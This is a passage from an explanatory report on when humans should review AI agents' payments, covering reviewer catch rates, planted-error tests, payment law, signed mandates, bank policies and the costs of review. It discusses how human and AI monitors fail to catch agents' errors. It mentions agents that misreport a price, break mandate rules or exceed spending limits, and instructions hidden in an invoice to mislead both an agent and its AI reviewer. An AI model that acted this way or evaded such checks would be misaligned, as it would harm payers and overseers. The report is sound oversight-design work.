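The Citibank and Bybit cases give a strong reason to provide reviewers with a separate source of facts, and the lending studies suggest who should use it. A purchasing manager who knows whether the goods arrived is a better reviewer than an accounts clerk who sees only the invoice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so supervision has to cover the work in progress. For a supplier payment, this could mean showing the reviewer which documents the agent opened and which it failed to find.

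Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues often made generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and the professionals in Gaudeul's study asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. An instruction such as "confirm the delivery in the warehouse system" is more useful than "check this payment carefully".

#### No time

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped them find more faults. Still, a reviewer with only two minutes has no time for some checks, such as phoning a supplier.

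If reviewers cost €48 an hour, the illustrative €12 pays for a 15-minute review. If a manager expects 20 reviews an hour, each takes three minutes and costs €2.40. If the catch rate also falls from 70% to 20%, the 15-minute review is the better choice for payments above €24,000. Below that amount, the three-minute review saves more after its cost, so using one time target for every payment makes little sense.

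#### Feedback

Feedback can make estimates worse. Green and Chen told some participants after each estimate whether the borrower had defaulted, and their scores fell to 0.779. Many began to guess close to 0% or 100%, as if a default proved that a sensible estimate of 30% had been wrong. By contrast, participants in the programming study fixed 28% of silent faults before seeing their results and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

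The two results probably differ because a program either has the fault or doesn't, while a defaulted loan may have been a reasonable risk. Payments are closer to programs in this respect, so a reviewer who learns that an invoice was a duplicate can look for the next duplicate.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A company can't learn its catch rate from real errors alone. If its reviewers see 300 payments a month, about seven a year are wrong on the illustrative figures, and the company may never hear about the ones they miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors or replays of near misses into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. For the example company, the test could work like this:

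1. Someone outside the review team copies real payments and adds realistic errors, such as a duplicate invoice or a changed bank account.
2. The payment system marks the copies where neither the reviewers nor the agent can see it, and blocks them even if a reviewer approves them.
3. The copies enter the normal queue at different times of day, including busy periods.
4. The company records which errors the reviewers stop, their reasons, and how many correct payments they hold by mistake.
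5. Reviewers learn about a missed error soon afterwards.

The test has to count mistaken holds because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The block in the second step has to work every time, or the test could send out real money.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The break-even amount would be almost €27,000 at the bottom of that interval and about €18,500 at the top, a range narrow enough to set a threshold. If they caught seven of only ten planted errors, the interval would be about 40% to 89%. Even fifty errors are too few to detect a modest decline, because a drop to 28 of the next 50 could easily be due to chance.

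An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who catch 35 of 50 errors might catch all 20 duplicates but only 15 of the 30 changed bank accounts. If fraud causes most of the losses, the 50% rate for changed accounts matters more than the overall 70%.

Planting five errors a month among 300 payments would also make reviewers see errors about nine times as often as before. They may pay more attention as a result, which is good for the company, but the measured catch rate may then overstate how many errors they would catch in a period without tests. The company should therefore keep planting errors, at unpredictable intervals.

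Some tests should cover the screen reviewers use as well as the reviewers themselves. In a copy of the system, staff could make the account shown on the screen differ from the one in the payment file. If reviewers can't see the difference with the information available to them, training them won't help.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests leaving some decisions to people, so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need. An accounts team that still prepares a few payments from scratch each week will probably know better what a correct payment looks like.

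### What poor review does to the threshold

The table shows how the catch rate affects the example company. All figures are illustrative, and the other inputs to the break-even formula are unchanged.

| Catch rate | A review pays for itself above | Average gain from reviewing a €100,000 payment, after the €12 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €21,400 | €44 |
| 40% | €37,500 | €20 |
| 20% | €75,000 | €4 |
| 14% | €107,100 | a loss of €0.80 |

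At a 20% catch rate, the break-even amount rises from €21,400 to €75,000. Poor review prevents fewer losses, so it is worth paying for less often. The 14% in the last row is close to what Anthropic measured among its testers. Payment reviewers may do much better, but a company that has never tested them with planted errors doesn't know their catch rate.

The board's €50,000 ceiling would still apply at 20% but would give the board little of the protection it wanted. The chance that reviewers miss at least one wrong payment among the 600 payments a year above €100,000 would rise from 30% to 62%. Until review improves, staff should prepare those 600 payments themselves.

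### Whether mandatory review mainly shifts blame

Critics think a worse problem than wasted money is that the firm can blame an employee for approving an agent's mistake, even if nobody could have found the error in the time allowed. Green and Chen use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for arrangements that place undue responsibility on the people operating a system instead of those who created it. They also cite research in which people felt less responsible for their actions when using automated systems. A reviewer may therefore feel less responsible for a decision that the firm can blame them for.

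Disciplining all three employees after the Revlon payment would not have fixed Citibank's warning, which left out the total. Blame can also make reviewers worse, because someone who fears it may hold every unusual payment or avoid reporting a near miss.

Defenders of human review also value it for reasons other than how many errors it catches. *Better Together* connects human oversight with fairness, including accountability and empathy. A person who is refused a loan may want someone to listen to their circumstances and answer for the decision, even if a model would predict defaults more accurately. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB accepts that a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. But Pan says the bank should be able to explain what risk the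 checkpoint controls.

For supplier payments, the critics are largely right about reviews that nobody has tested. A supplier doesn't need empathy from the person approving an invoice, so the review is useful mainly for the errors it stops. The case for a human reviewer is stronger for loan refusals and account closures, but it fails if the reviewer has no time to listen or no power to change the result.

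The firm can make blame-shifting harder by naming a manager who is responsible for the reviewers' catch rate, their workload and the design of the review screen. If reviewers catch only 20% of planted errors and that manager leaves the checkpoint unchanged, the manager is mainly responsible for the next missed error. The reviewer should still answer for approving a payment without opening it.

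## When the agent belongs to the customer

When a customer's personal agent pays a bill or moves savings, the human who has to intervene is the account holder. The bank cannot choose, train or test that person the way a company can with the people who review its own agent. The bank may not know that an agent is involved. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent logging in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did.

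### What payment law expects of the payer

In Britain and the EU, many electronic payments require strong customer authentication. The payer has to prove their identity with at least two independent elements, drawn from something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The payer must also know the amount and the payee, according to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*.

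When someone buys a €90 train ticket online, for example, the bank's app might show the price and the name of the rail company, then ask for a fingerprint. The phone and fingerprint identify the payer, and the message shows them what they are agreeing to.

When an agent chooses the purchase later, the buyer may not be available to prove who they are once the amount and payee are known. Suppose the buyer tells an agent on Monday to find a train ticket for under €100, and the agent picks one and pays on Thursday night. The buyer can prove their identity on Monday, but there is no amount or payee to show them until Thursday night, when they are asleep.

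Some customers get around this by giving the agent their password and access to their text messages. If the bank sends security codes by text, the agent can then supply both the password and the code by itself, so they no longer show that the customer is present.

An agent may be able to make payments lawfully without the customer authenticating each one. The customer could authenticate while setting up the agent, which then acts on that authority, or the provider could turn an authenticated card into a token, a substitute number that the agent uses for later payments. Solicitors Journal cautions that such arrangements must meet the legal requirements in substance as well as form.

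The exemption for trusted beneficiaries is an example of a rule that fixes when the human must act. The customer puts a shop on a list, and later payments to that shop need no fresh authentication. This suits an agent that reorders groceries from one supermarket, but for an agent that compares twenty shops, the customer would need to list all twenty. The list restricts whom the agent can pay but not how much it spends, so the customer would also need a cumulative limit. The agent must not be able to edit the list, just as it must not be able to edit suppliers' bank details.

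### What the new EU regulation changes

The EU is about to replace its payment rules. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament plans to vote on the new Payment Services Regulation on 14 December 2026. If it passes and the EU publishes it early in 2027, its main refund rules will apply from around the end of 2028. Agents will operate under the current rules for about two more years.

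The regulation keeps strong customer authentication but specifies more precisely when providers must apply it, including for payments that a merchant initiates, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Authentication must be free and must not depend solely on a smartphone. Providers must also let customers set their own transaction limits, and must be able to delay suspicious payments, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*. A limit that the bank enforces is especially useful to a customer who uses an agent.

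Banks and other providers will have to check the payee's name against the account number for all credit transfers, and warn the payer if the two don't match. This requirement applies six months later than the rest. Soft blocks like this warning work badly on agents, so a bank that knows it is dealing with an agent should hold the payment until the customer responds.

The refund rules matter most when an agent makes a mistake. The payer's provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. A buyer who set a €100 limit and finds a €140 charge has a good argument that they never authorised it. The argument is much weaker if the agent stayed within the limit but spent €80 on a ticket for the wrong day.

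The regulation also gives consumers a refund if a fraudster impersonating their bank tricks them into paying. The bank can refuse if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The outcome is less clear if the fraudster deceives the customer's agent instead. A bank might also argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent in itself.

### Signed mandates

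One way to deal with the gap between Monday and Thursday is to have the customer sign the agent's mandate digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the document.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works on secure sign-in, has since taken over its development. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the companies that handle the payment verify it. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only the customer's limits, and "closed" once it describes a particular purchase.

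#### With the customer present

If the customer is present to approve the purchase, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to the contents and the price. The customer then sees the final basket on a "trusted surface" and signs closed mandates for it. This surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model, so that the agent can't misreport the price.

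This is much like ordinary online shopping. The agent has done the searching, but the customer still sees the amount and the payee before paying, as strong customer authentication requires.

#### With the customer absent

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. If the tickets turn out to cost $940, the purchase works like this:

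1. The agent tells the customer what it understands the task to be. The customer confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and signs open mandates containing the limits, an expiry date and the agent's public key.
2. The tickets go on sale. The agent chooses two, and the merchant signs a basket for $940.
3. The agent closes the mandates by signing them with its own key. Nobody asks the customer.
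4. The company that holds the customer's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the customer's limits and releases a payment credential. The card network may check the payment too.
5. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the customer's conditions.
6. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this basket and takes the payment. The agent receives receipts for the order and the payment.

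To stop an agent from using one permission for several purchases, the specification forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. Compliance depends partly on the agent itself, and a faulty agent might break the rule. The wallet should therefore keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used.

The merchant can also insist on bringing the customer back into the decision. In an example from the first version of AP2, the merchant has three kinds of seat that fit the request and can't tell which the customer wants, so it asks the customer to choose. It could instead have sold the cheapest suitable tickets without asking. The merchant therefore controls one of the triggers for human intervention, and its interests differ from the customer's. A merchant who expects returns will ask more often than one who fears losing the sale. The bank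 that issued the card can also bring the customer back by demanding fresh authentication.

#### What the payment network can check

Mastercard and Google released a related framework, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised, which everyone involved can consult in a dispute (Fourez, 2026).

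Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), builds the record in layers. The customer first receives a credential, valid for about a year, that links their card to a key on their device. They use that key to sign either a final purchase or a set of limits. If they sign limits, the agent adds its own signature when it buys something. The agent's signature has one part for the payment network and another for the merchant, and a shared code shows that both parts describe the same purchase.

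| | Customer present | Customer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer approves | The final basket and price | Limits on what the agent may buy |
| Who signs the final purchase | The customer | The agent |
| How long the customer's signature lasts | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |
| How long the agent's signature lasts | The agent doesn't sign | About 5 minutes |
| What the customer's signature shows | The customer approved this purchase | The customer approved limits, which others can compare with the purchase |

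Thirty days is a long time to leave a permission open. If an attacker took control of the agent on the second day, the limits would be the only protection for the next four weeks, unless the customer noticed and cancelled the mandate.

The limits also cover less than customers may expect. One of the specification's examples is an instruction to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from the shop Tennis Warehouse. Software can check the shop and the total when the agent pays, but it treats brand, colour and size only as background information. An agent that bought a child's racket for $290 could therefore pass both checks.

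A valid signature also doesn't prove that the purchase complied with payment law. Mastercard's specification includes no claim that it satisfies strong customer authentication requirements. The tennis customer at least knew the payee and the maximum amount, but someone who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes anywhere once the price drops below $100 doesn't know who the payee will be.

### How banks have responded

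Most large US banks are not waiting for these standards. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and within weeks several banks restricted outside agents or changed their terms.

| Bank | Policy on customers' outside agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them, and from 1 January 2027 will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own |
| Citi | Doesn't allow them to log in or make transactions, and holds customers who give them access responsible |
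| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money |
| Bank of America | Limits their access while it works out who is liable |
| Wells Fargo | Has allowed them at the customer's own risk since 24 November 2026, and treats everything they do as authorised |
| PNC | From December 2026, bars them from making transactions unless it specifically permits them |

Several of these banks still let customers share account data with outside services that can read it but not move money. An agent with this read-only access is at the "assist" level of the ladder of authority.

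Banks have good security reasons for these policies. If a customer's agent and a thief's program both log in with the same password, the bank can't tell them apart. But there is little evidence of harm so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Schwab blocks attempts by agents to move money 10 to 20 times a week, a number its chief executive does not consider high.

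Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents' access to accounts. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an agent could automatically move spare cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, almost half their combined profits.

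Bank of America wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. That would stop some thefts, but it would also keep deposits in place, because many customers never get around to moving their savings. A bank concerned mainly with security could offer agents separate access, with an identity and a limit for each one. Schwab is developing controlled connections that will not let agents move money, and JPMorgan has given no date for direct access.

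US regulators could settle part of this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is rewriting its open banking rule, which governs how customers share account data with other companies. According to National Law Review, the final version will probably influence whether banks must treat an agent as an authorised third party.

Terms that put the risk on customers go further than blocking. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's new terms make customers responsible for what an agent does with their account, even if someone hacks it. But a bank can't necessarily remove its legal duties by contract. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that existing consumer protections may still apply to unauthorised electronic transfers.

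Businesses should read their terms too. National Law Review suggests that banks consider similar clauses in their cash management agreements with companies. If the example agent logged in to the company's bank with an employee's password, such a clause could leave the company to bear the whole loss from a wrong payment.

Leong Yung Chee, finance chief of the Singaporean bank UOB, takes a more moderate position. In The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings*, Leong calls agents' access to accounts inevitable "but within bounds", and argues that neither the public nor the rules that protect consumers and banks are ready for agents that authorise payments. Leong accepts that a bank is responsible for the tools it provides. If the bank's own AI gives bad advice that leads to a transaction, the customer will sue the bank, not the software company.

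### What the Mills Review proposes

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) expects people to move from approving each action an AI agent takes to setting limits and watching the results. One in five British adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. About 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, though few realise that formal complaint and compensation routes won't apply.

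Mills finds that Britain isn't ready for customers to use their own agents. The payment rules are built around a human approving each payment, and open banking requires the customer to click "approve", which doesn't work for an agent that acts over days or weeks. Britain has no register of companies that operate agents, and banks have no reliable way to tell an agent that contacts them from an impostor.

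The review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. It would include:

- minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a mandate that others can verify, with a defined scope, limits and a way to cancel it;
- a link between each agent and an identity;
- clear responsibility under existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers;
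- standards for the evidence firms keep about what agents did, and for intervening when an agent exceeds its limits.

Mills would build these standards into the FCA's existing work on open finance, which extends data sharing beyond bank accounts to products such as savings and insurance. According to the review, agents may spread faster than this work progresses. The main alternative is a separate protocol for trusted agents, and the FCA could do both. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to act on these recommendations.

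The review's most useful point about when a human must intervene concerns liability. A bank that doesn't know who will pay for an outside agent's mistake will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step, so many confirmations may have little to do with how risky the payment is. Clearer rules on who pays could remove some of these confirmations even if the agents don't improve.

### Confirming each purchase or giving standing consent

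Confirming each purchase has a large advantage because the customer knows what they wanted. The customer can see at once that the agent has chosen an adult racket by mistake, which no payment network can detect. The customer's approval also gives the merchant and the bank strong evidence that the payment was genuine.

The main objection to constant confirmation is that it removes much of the reason for having an agent. A concert may sell out before the customer looks at their phone, and frequent requests can lead to approval fatigue.

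Standing consent avoids the interruptions, and people already use agents on a large scale. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million transactions initiated by agents in one week in February 2026, according to Mills. Standing consent could also help people who would otherwise leave their savings earning 0.1%. But customers setting the limits have to foresee what might go wrong, and few would think to rule out a child's racket.

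The break-even formula for supplier payments can also be applied to customers' purchases. Suppose confirming a purchase takes 30 seconds and the customer values their time at €12 an hour, so each confirmation costs €0.10. If 1% of purchases are wrong, the customer can't recover 30% of the money spent on those, and they notice 70% of errors when confirming, then confirmation is worthwhile for purchases above 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about €48. These illustrative figures suggest standing consent for groceries and confirmation for flights, with exceptions for purchases that can't wait.

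The choice also affects who bears the loss. The first version of AP2 lists the evidence each side could use in a dispute. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the customer approves the basket, the signed basket counts against the customer. If the agent buys the wrong shoes without asking, the parties compare the purchase with the limits the customer signed. Gong (2026) argues more generally in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that every important step has to stay within the mandate, so it is no longer enough to ask whether the account holder gave authority.

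The table shows where losses would probably fall, given that evidence. Card networks set their own liability rules, and a bank's terms may put more of the loss on the customer.

| What goes wrong | Customer confirms each purchase | Customer gives standing consent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses badly but stays within its limits | The customer, who approved it | The customer, unless the merchant accepts a return |
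| The agent exceeds its limits | The customer, if the final basket showed this and they approved it | The agent's provider, or whoever should have checked the limits |
| The merchant doesn't deliver | The merchant | The merchant |
| A thief takes over the agent | The bank in the EU, unless the customer was grossly negligent | The same, though the parties may dispute whether the customer's consent covered the payment |

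Confirmation protects banks and merchants as well as customers, because a customer who taps "approve" becomes responsible for the agent's mistakes. This is fair if the screen clearly showed the mistake, but much less fair if the customer had to find it among 40 items in a grocery order.

It is harder to say who should pay when an agent exceeds its limits. Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance on liability for payments that agents initiate, and suggests that contracts should define when an agent acts for the customer and how the parties share losses. Richard Wormald, Mastercard's president for Asia-Pacific, expects that agents may eventually have to take on some liability, which in practice would fall on the companies that provide them.

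It seems right for the agent's provider to pay for errors outside the mandate, because the provider can test and correct the agent, while a customer can do little more than stop using it. Providers would have less reason to make agents careful if customers always paid, and banks would go back to asking for a confirmation at every step if the loss always fell on them. A bank or merchant that accepts a signed limit and then lets through a payment above it should share the loss, since checking a number against a limit is the easiest part of the process.

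## What intervention costs and when to relax it

Confirming a purchase takes a customer a few seconds, but a company that reviews its agent's payments has to employ people to do it. The table compares five policies for the example agent over a month. The figures are illustrative. They use the same inputs as the break-even formula and assume that 300 payments, worth €31.25 million in total, exceed the €21,400 threshold.

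| Payments a human reviews | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Loss averted | Reviews plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | €0 | €0 | €38,560 |
| Above €100,000 | 50 | €600 | €11,200 | €27,960 |
| Above €21,400 | 300 | €3,600 | €17,500 | €24,660 |
| Above €10,000 | 600 | €7,200 | €20,440 | €25,320 |
| All | 10,000 | €120,000 | €26,990 | €131,570 |

Reviewing every payment is by far the worst policy, costing more than three times as much as reviewing none. Reviewing the 50 largest payments averts almost €19 in losses for every euro spent. Increasing reviews from 600 to 10,000 costs another €112,800 but averts only about €6,600 more in losses.

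The three middle policies are within about €3,300 of one another, so the company can choose between them on other grounds, such as how good its reviewers are. At a catch rate of 20%, reviewing payments above €10,000 would avert €5,800 in losses and cost €7,200, whereas reviewing those above €100,000 would still avert five times what it cost.

### Sixteen reviewers or one

At 15 minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 2,500 hours, a month's work for about sixteen full-time employees at 160 hours each. The 600 reviews above €10,000 take 150 hours, so one person could do them in a month.

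Relying on one person would work poorly, though, because someone who is busy for 150 hours out of 160 has almost no slack, and requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, where both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average payment would wait 3 hours 45 minutes before the reviewer opened it. With two people sharing the queue, the average wait drops to about four minutes. The second person can spend most of the day on other work, so the cost per review need not rise much. The company also needs somebody to cover holidays.

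### What the sum leaves out

Delay can cancel much of the gain. Payments above €10,000 total €36.5 million a month. If review made each of them a day late and suppliers charged 10% a year in interest, the company would owe €10,000 a month, which would reduce its net gain of €13,200 to €3,200. It can avoid nearly all of this interest by having the agent propose payments several days before they are due. An insurer can't do the same with claims, because customers want to be paid as soon as possible.

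When the law requires a human to make a decision such as a loan approval, the firm has to pay for a human even if that costs more than it is expected to save. The same applies to actions that need a human whatever the amount, like changing a supplier's bank details.

Monthly averages also don't show how rarely the largest savings occur. Reviewing the 50 payments above €100,000 each month prevents an average of €11,200 in losses, but it prevents nothing in most months and €160,000 about once every fourteen months. There is a 66% chance that six months of these reviews will stop no errors. A manager looking for savings would then see 300 reviews with no result and might well abolish them, even though they are the company's most valuable checkpoint.

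### What banks have gained from agents

Most published figures come from consultancies and from banks describing their own projects. Sisodia's review of the evidence treats the banks' accounts as records of what they deployed, not as independent proof that AI caused the gains.

Many of the published figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises banks on AI. It has seen banks cut human processing time in investigations of suspicious transactions by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. It also says the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against a checklist, though a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. People still made the final decisions, which suggests that a bank can save a lot of labour without giving up human judgement.

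How much banks gain from AI seems to depend on how humans are involved. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* reports that productivity rises by 15% to 20% when banks use AI mainly to help human investigators. It reports a larger saving when agents collect the evidence and draft the report themselves, but the two figures measure different things, and McKinsey sells help with the second approach.

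The Tribune's *AI could reshape banking economics as early adopters see nearly 3x returns* gives McKinsey's results for 52 uses of agents in banking. The average project paid for itself in about 10 months, with an estimated return of 2.9 times the investment over three years. But in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI made individuals more productive, and only 6% credited it with a significant share of profit. Saving time on a task raises profit only if the firm uses that time well.

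### Where the 70% to 75% figure comes from

People who argue against human review often cite a finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Pan of MongoDB cited it in The Business Times. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which puts the cost of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for a model's work, at 20% to 25%.

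The figure covers only the variable costs of one type of agent. It leaves out cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey does not say how many banks the figure is based on or how it was calculated, so it is best treated as a consultancy's estimate from its own projects.

Even if the figure is accurate, a high share doesn't show that a firm has too much oversight. Suppose the example agent's tokens cost €0.20 a payment, or €2,000 a month. Reviewing payments above €10,000 would account for 78% of the combined cost of tokens and reviews, yet those reviews avert losses of almost three times what they cost. If tokens became cheaper, the share would rise even if the number of reviews stayed the same.

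McKinsey's example of opening a bank account is more useful because it compares the whole cost before and after. The work needs five to seven agents and two to four teams of people to oversee them, and McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs. It estimates that the total cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. If that is roughly right, a bank can pay for expensive oversight and still save a lot of money. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need an exception, which is also a better way to save money than telling reviewers to hurry.

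### Whether human approval can scale

Many firms argue that human approval will stop working as the number of agents grows. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised, several participants also said that the usual way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable for agents. They suggested more testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of the whole system instead.

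Members of the AI Consortium, a group of bankers, technologists and academics that advises British regulators, raised similar doubts. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, one member expected errors to become so numerous and varied that firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time. Others thought human involvement would become harder to sustain as agents moved from back offices into markets. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that members suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and strange inputs to see how its systems respond.

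The argument combines three problems that don't all have the same answer. The first is volume. If the example company grew tenfold, reviewing every payment would take about 160 people. Reviewing only those above €10,000 would take nine or ten, and would prevent €204,000 in losses a month at a cost of €72,000. Because the benefit grows as fast as the cost, higher volume is a reason not to review every payment but little reason to stop reviewing the large ones.

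Speed is a much stronger objection. Nobody can approve each order from an agent that trades every second, so the only realistic control is to set limits that pause it automatically. Complexity is also a problem, because a reviewer may be unable to judge an action that depends on hundreds of earlier steps. The firm can sometimes review the work earlier, for example by having someone check the agent's reading of a contract before it pays any bonuses.

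Firms propose monitoring outcomes and testing before deployment instead of requiring human approval. Monitoring reveals a wrong payment only after the money has left, which is acceptable for €300 but may be disastrous for €400,000. Testing can't prove that a rare error will never occur. These methods can replace human approval where the firm can afford the mistakes it discovers late, but elsewhere they work better alongside it.

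Regulators have not accepted the broad version of the argument. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB still asked firms in October to set risk-based triggers for human approval. The industry has also formally requested less than its rhetoric suggests. GFMA, which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may be more sustainable than manual review for lower-risk and internal uses. Regulators and the industry therefore disagree fairly little about a €400,000 payment and much more about who decides which uses are lower-risk.

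### AI reviewers as a first filter

An AI reviewer could check all 10,000 payments and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are already experimenting with using AI to oversee AI, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*. The approach is attractive because software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check blocked far more of them than the human testers did.

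Suppose the AI reviewer costs €0.10 a payment and, like the detector described earlier, flags 80% of wrong payments and 1% of correct ones. People then review about 116 flagged payments and catch 70% of the errors among them. On these illustrative figures, the company prevents €21,600 in losses a month and spends €2,400. The net gain is €19,200, compared with €13,900 from reviewing payments over €21,400.

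The result depends on the AI reviewer detecting errors that the agent missed. Suppose 60% of the agent's errors have causes that also mislead the reviewer, such as a forged delivery note that both accept. If the reviewer detects only 10% of those errors and still detects 80% of the rest, it finds 38% overall. The net gain then drops to about €8,000, and the company would have done better to keep its human threshold.

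Buying the two models from different vendors may not solve this. Members of the AI Consortium warned in February that firms could suffer related failures even where the underlying models differ, because their systems share dependencies and weak points. Two different models that read the same forged document can make the same mistake. The Financial Stability Board's June draft says that comparing one model with another helps most when the second uses different data or a different method. For payments, that means giving the reviewer the warehouse's delivery records and the supplier's confirmed bank account, and withholding the agent's explanation. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice is then less likely to reach both the agent and the reviewer.

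When the company tests the reviewer, it should include every real error it has found. Errors that staff invent may be easier for the reviewer to detect than errors the agent makes itself, so a test using only invented errors could produce the 80% figure when the true figure was 38%.

The safest arrangement lets the AI reviewer add human reviews but never cancel them. For example, it can hold a €900 payment for human review, but it can't release a €60,000 payment that requires one. If the AI reviewer is useless, the company wastes €1,000 a month and the time spent on false alarms, but keeps its other protection.

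Oversight by AI agents also costs money. The Tribune reports a McKinsey estimate that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may need to work on quality assurance and traceability. A bank that expects to replace ten human checkers with one extra agent has probably underestimated the cost.

### Starting without authority

A company doesn't know a new agent's error rate, so the sensible first step is a trial in which the agent has no authority. The agent proposes payments while staff make them as before, and the company compares the two. The agent's mistakes cost nothing because staff don't act on its proposals.

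Staff investigate every case where they and the agent disagree. They should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, since both may have made the same error. At 500 payments a working day, the trial would produce 3,000 comparisons in six days, but a full month is a better minimum because six days might not include a month-end, when unusual invoices tend to arrive.

Trials are useful only if the firm is prepared to act on a bad result. The FSB's June draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing method. Testing showed that the model did not consistently do so and that its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the model and kept the existing method.

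A trial still can't show how the agent would handle the consequences of its own payments, or how it would handle fraudsters, who have no reason to probe a system that can't pay them. The FSB draft suggests limiting an agent's contact with outside systems until the firm is confident that the agent can deal with them safely. The company could therefore let the agent pay small invoices from established suppliers first.

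Sisodia's "Decision Delegation Matrix" sorts decisions by how serious and hard to reverse they are, and by how well someone can verify them independently. People keep decisions that have serious consequences and are hard to verify. If the consequences are serious but verification is strong, the AI may prepare the action, but a human signs it off. The AI acts automatically only on decisions that are minor, reversible and easy to verify. Sisodia synthesized the matrix from other people's research and has not tested it, but it guards against the common mistake of extending an agent's authority because the agent has performed well on something easier.

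### The rule of three

The limit described earlier, which statisticians call the rule of three, shows how many correct actions are enough to support a given error rate. After *n* actions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A run of 3,000 actions without an error supports a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of making no errors in that many actions.

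The rule applies only when there are no errors. The table extends it to trials that find a few.

| Errors found | Upper limit after 3,000 actions (95% confidence) | Actions needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |

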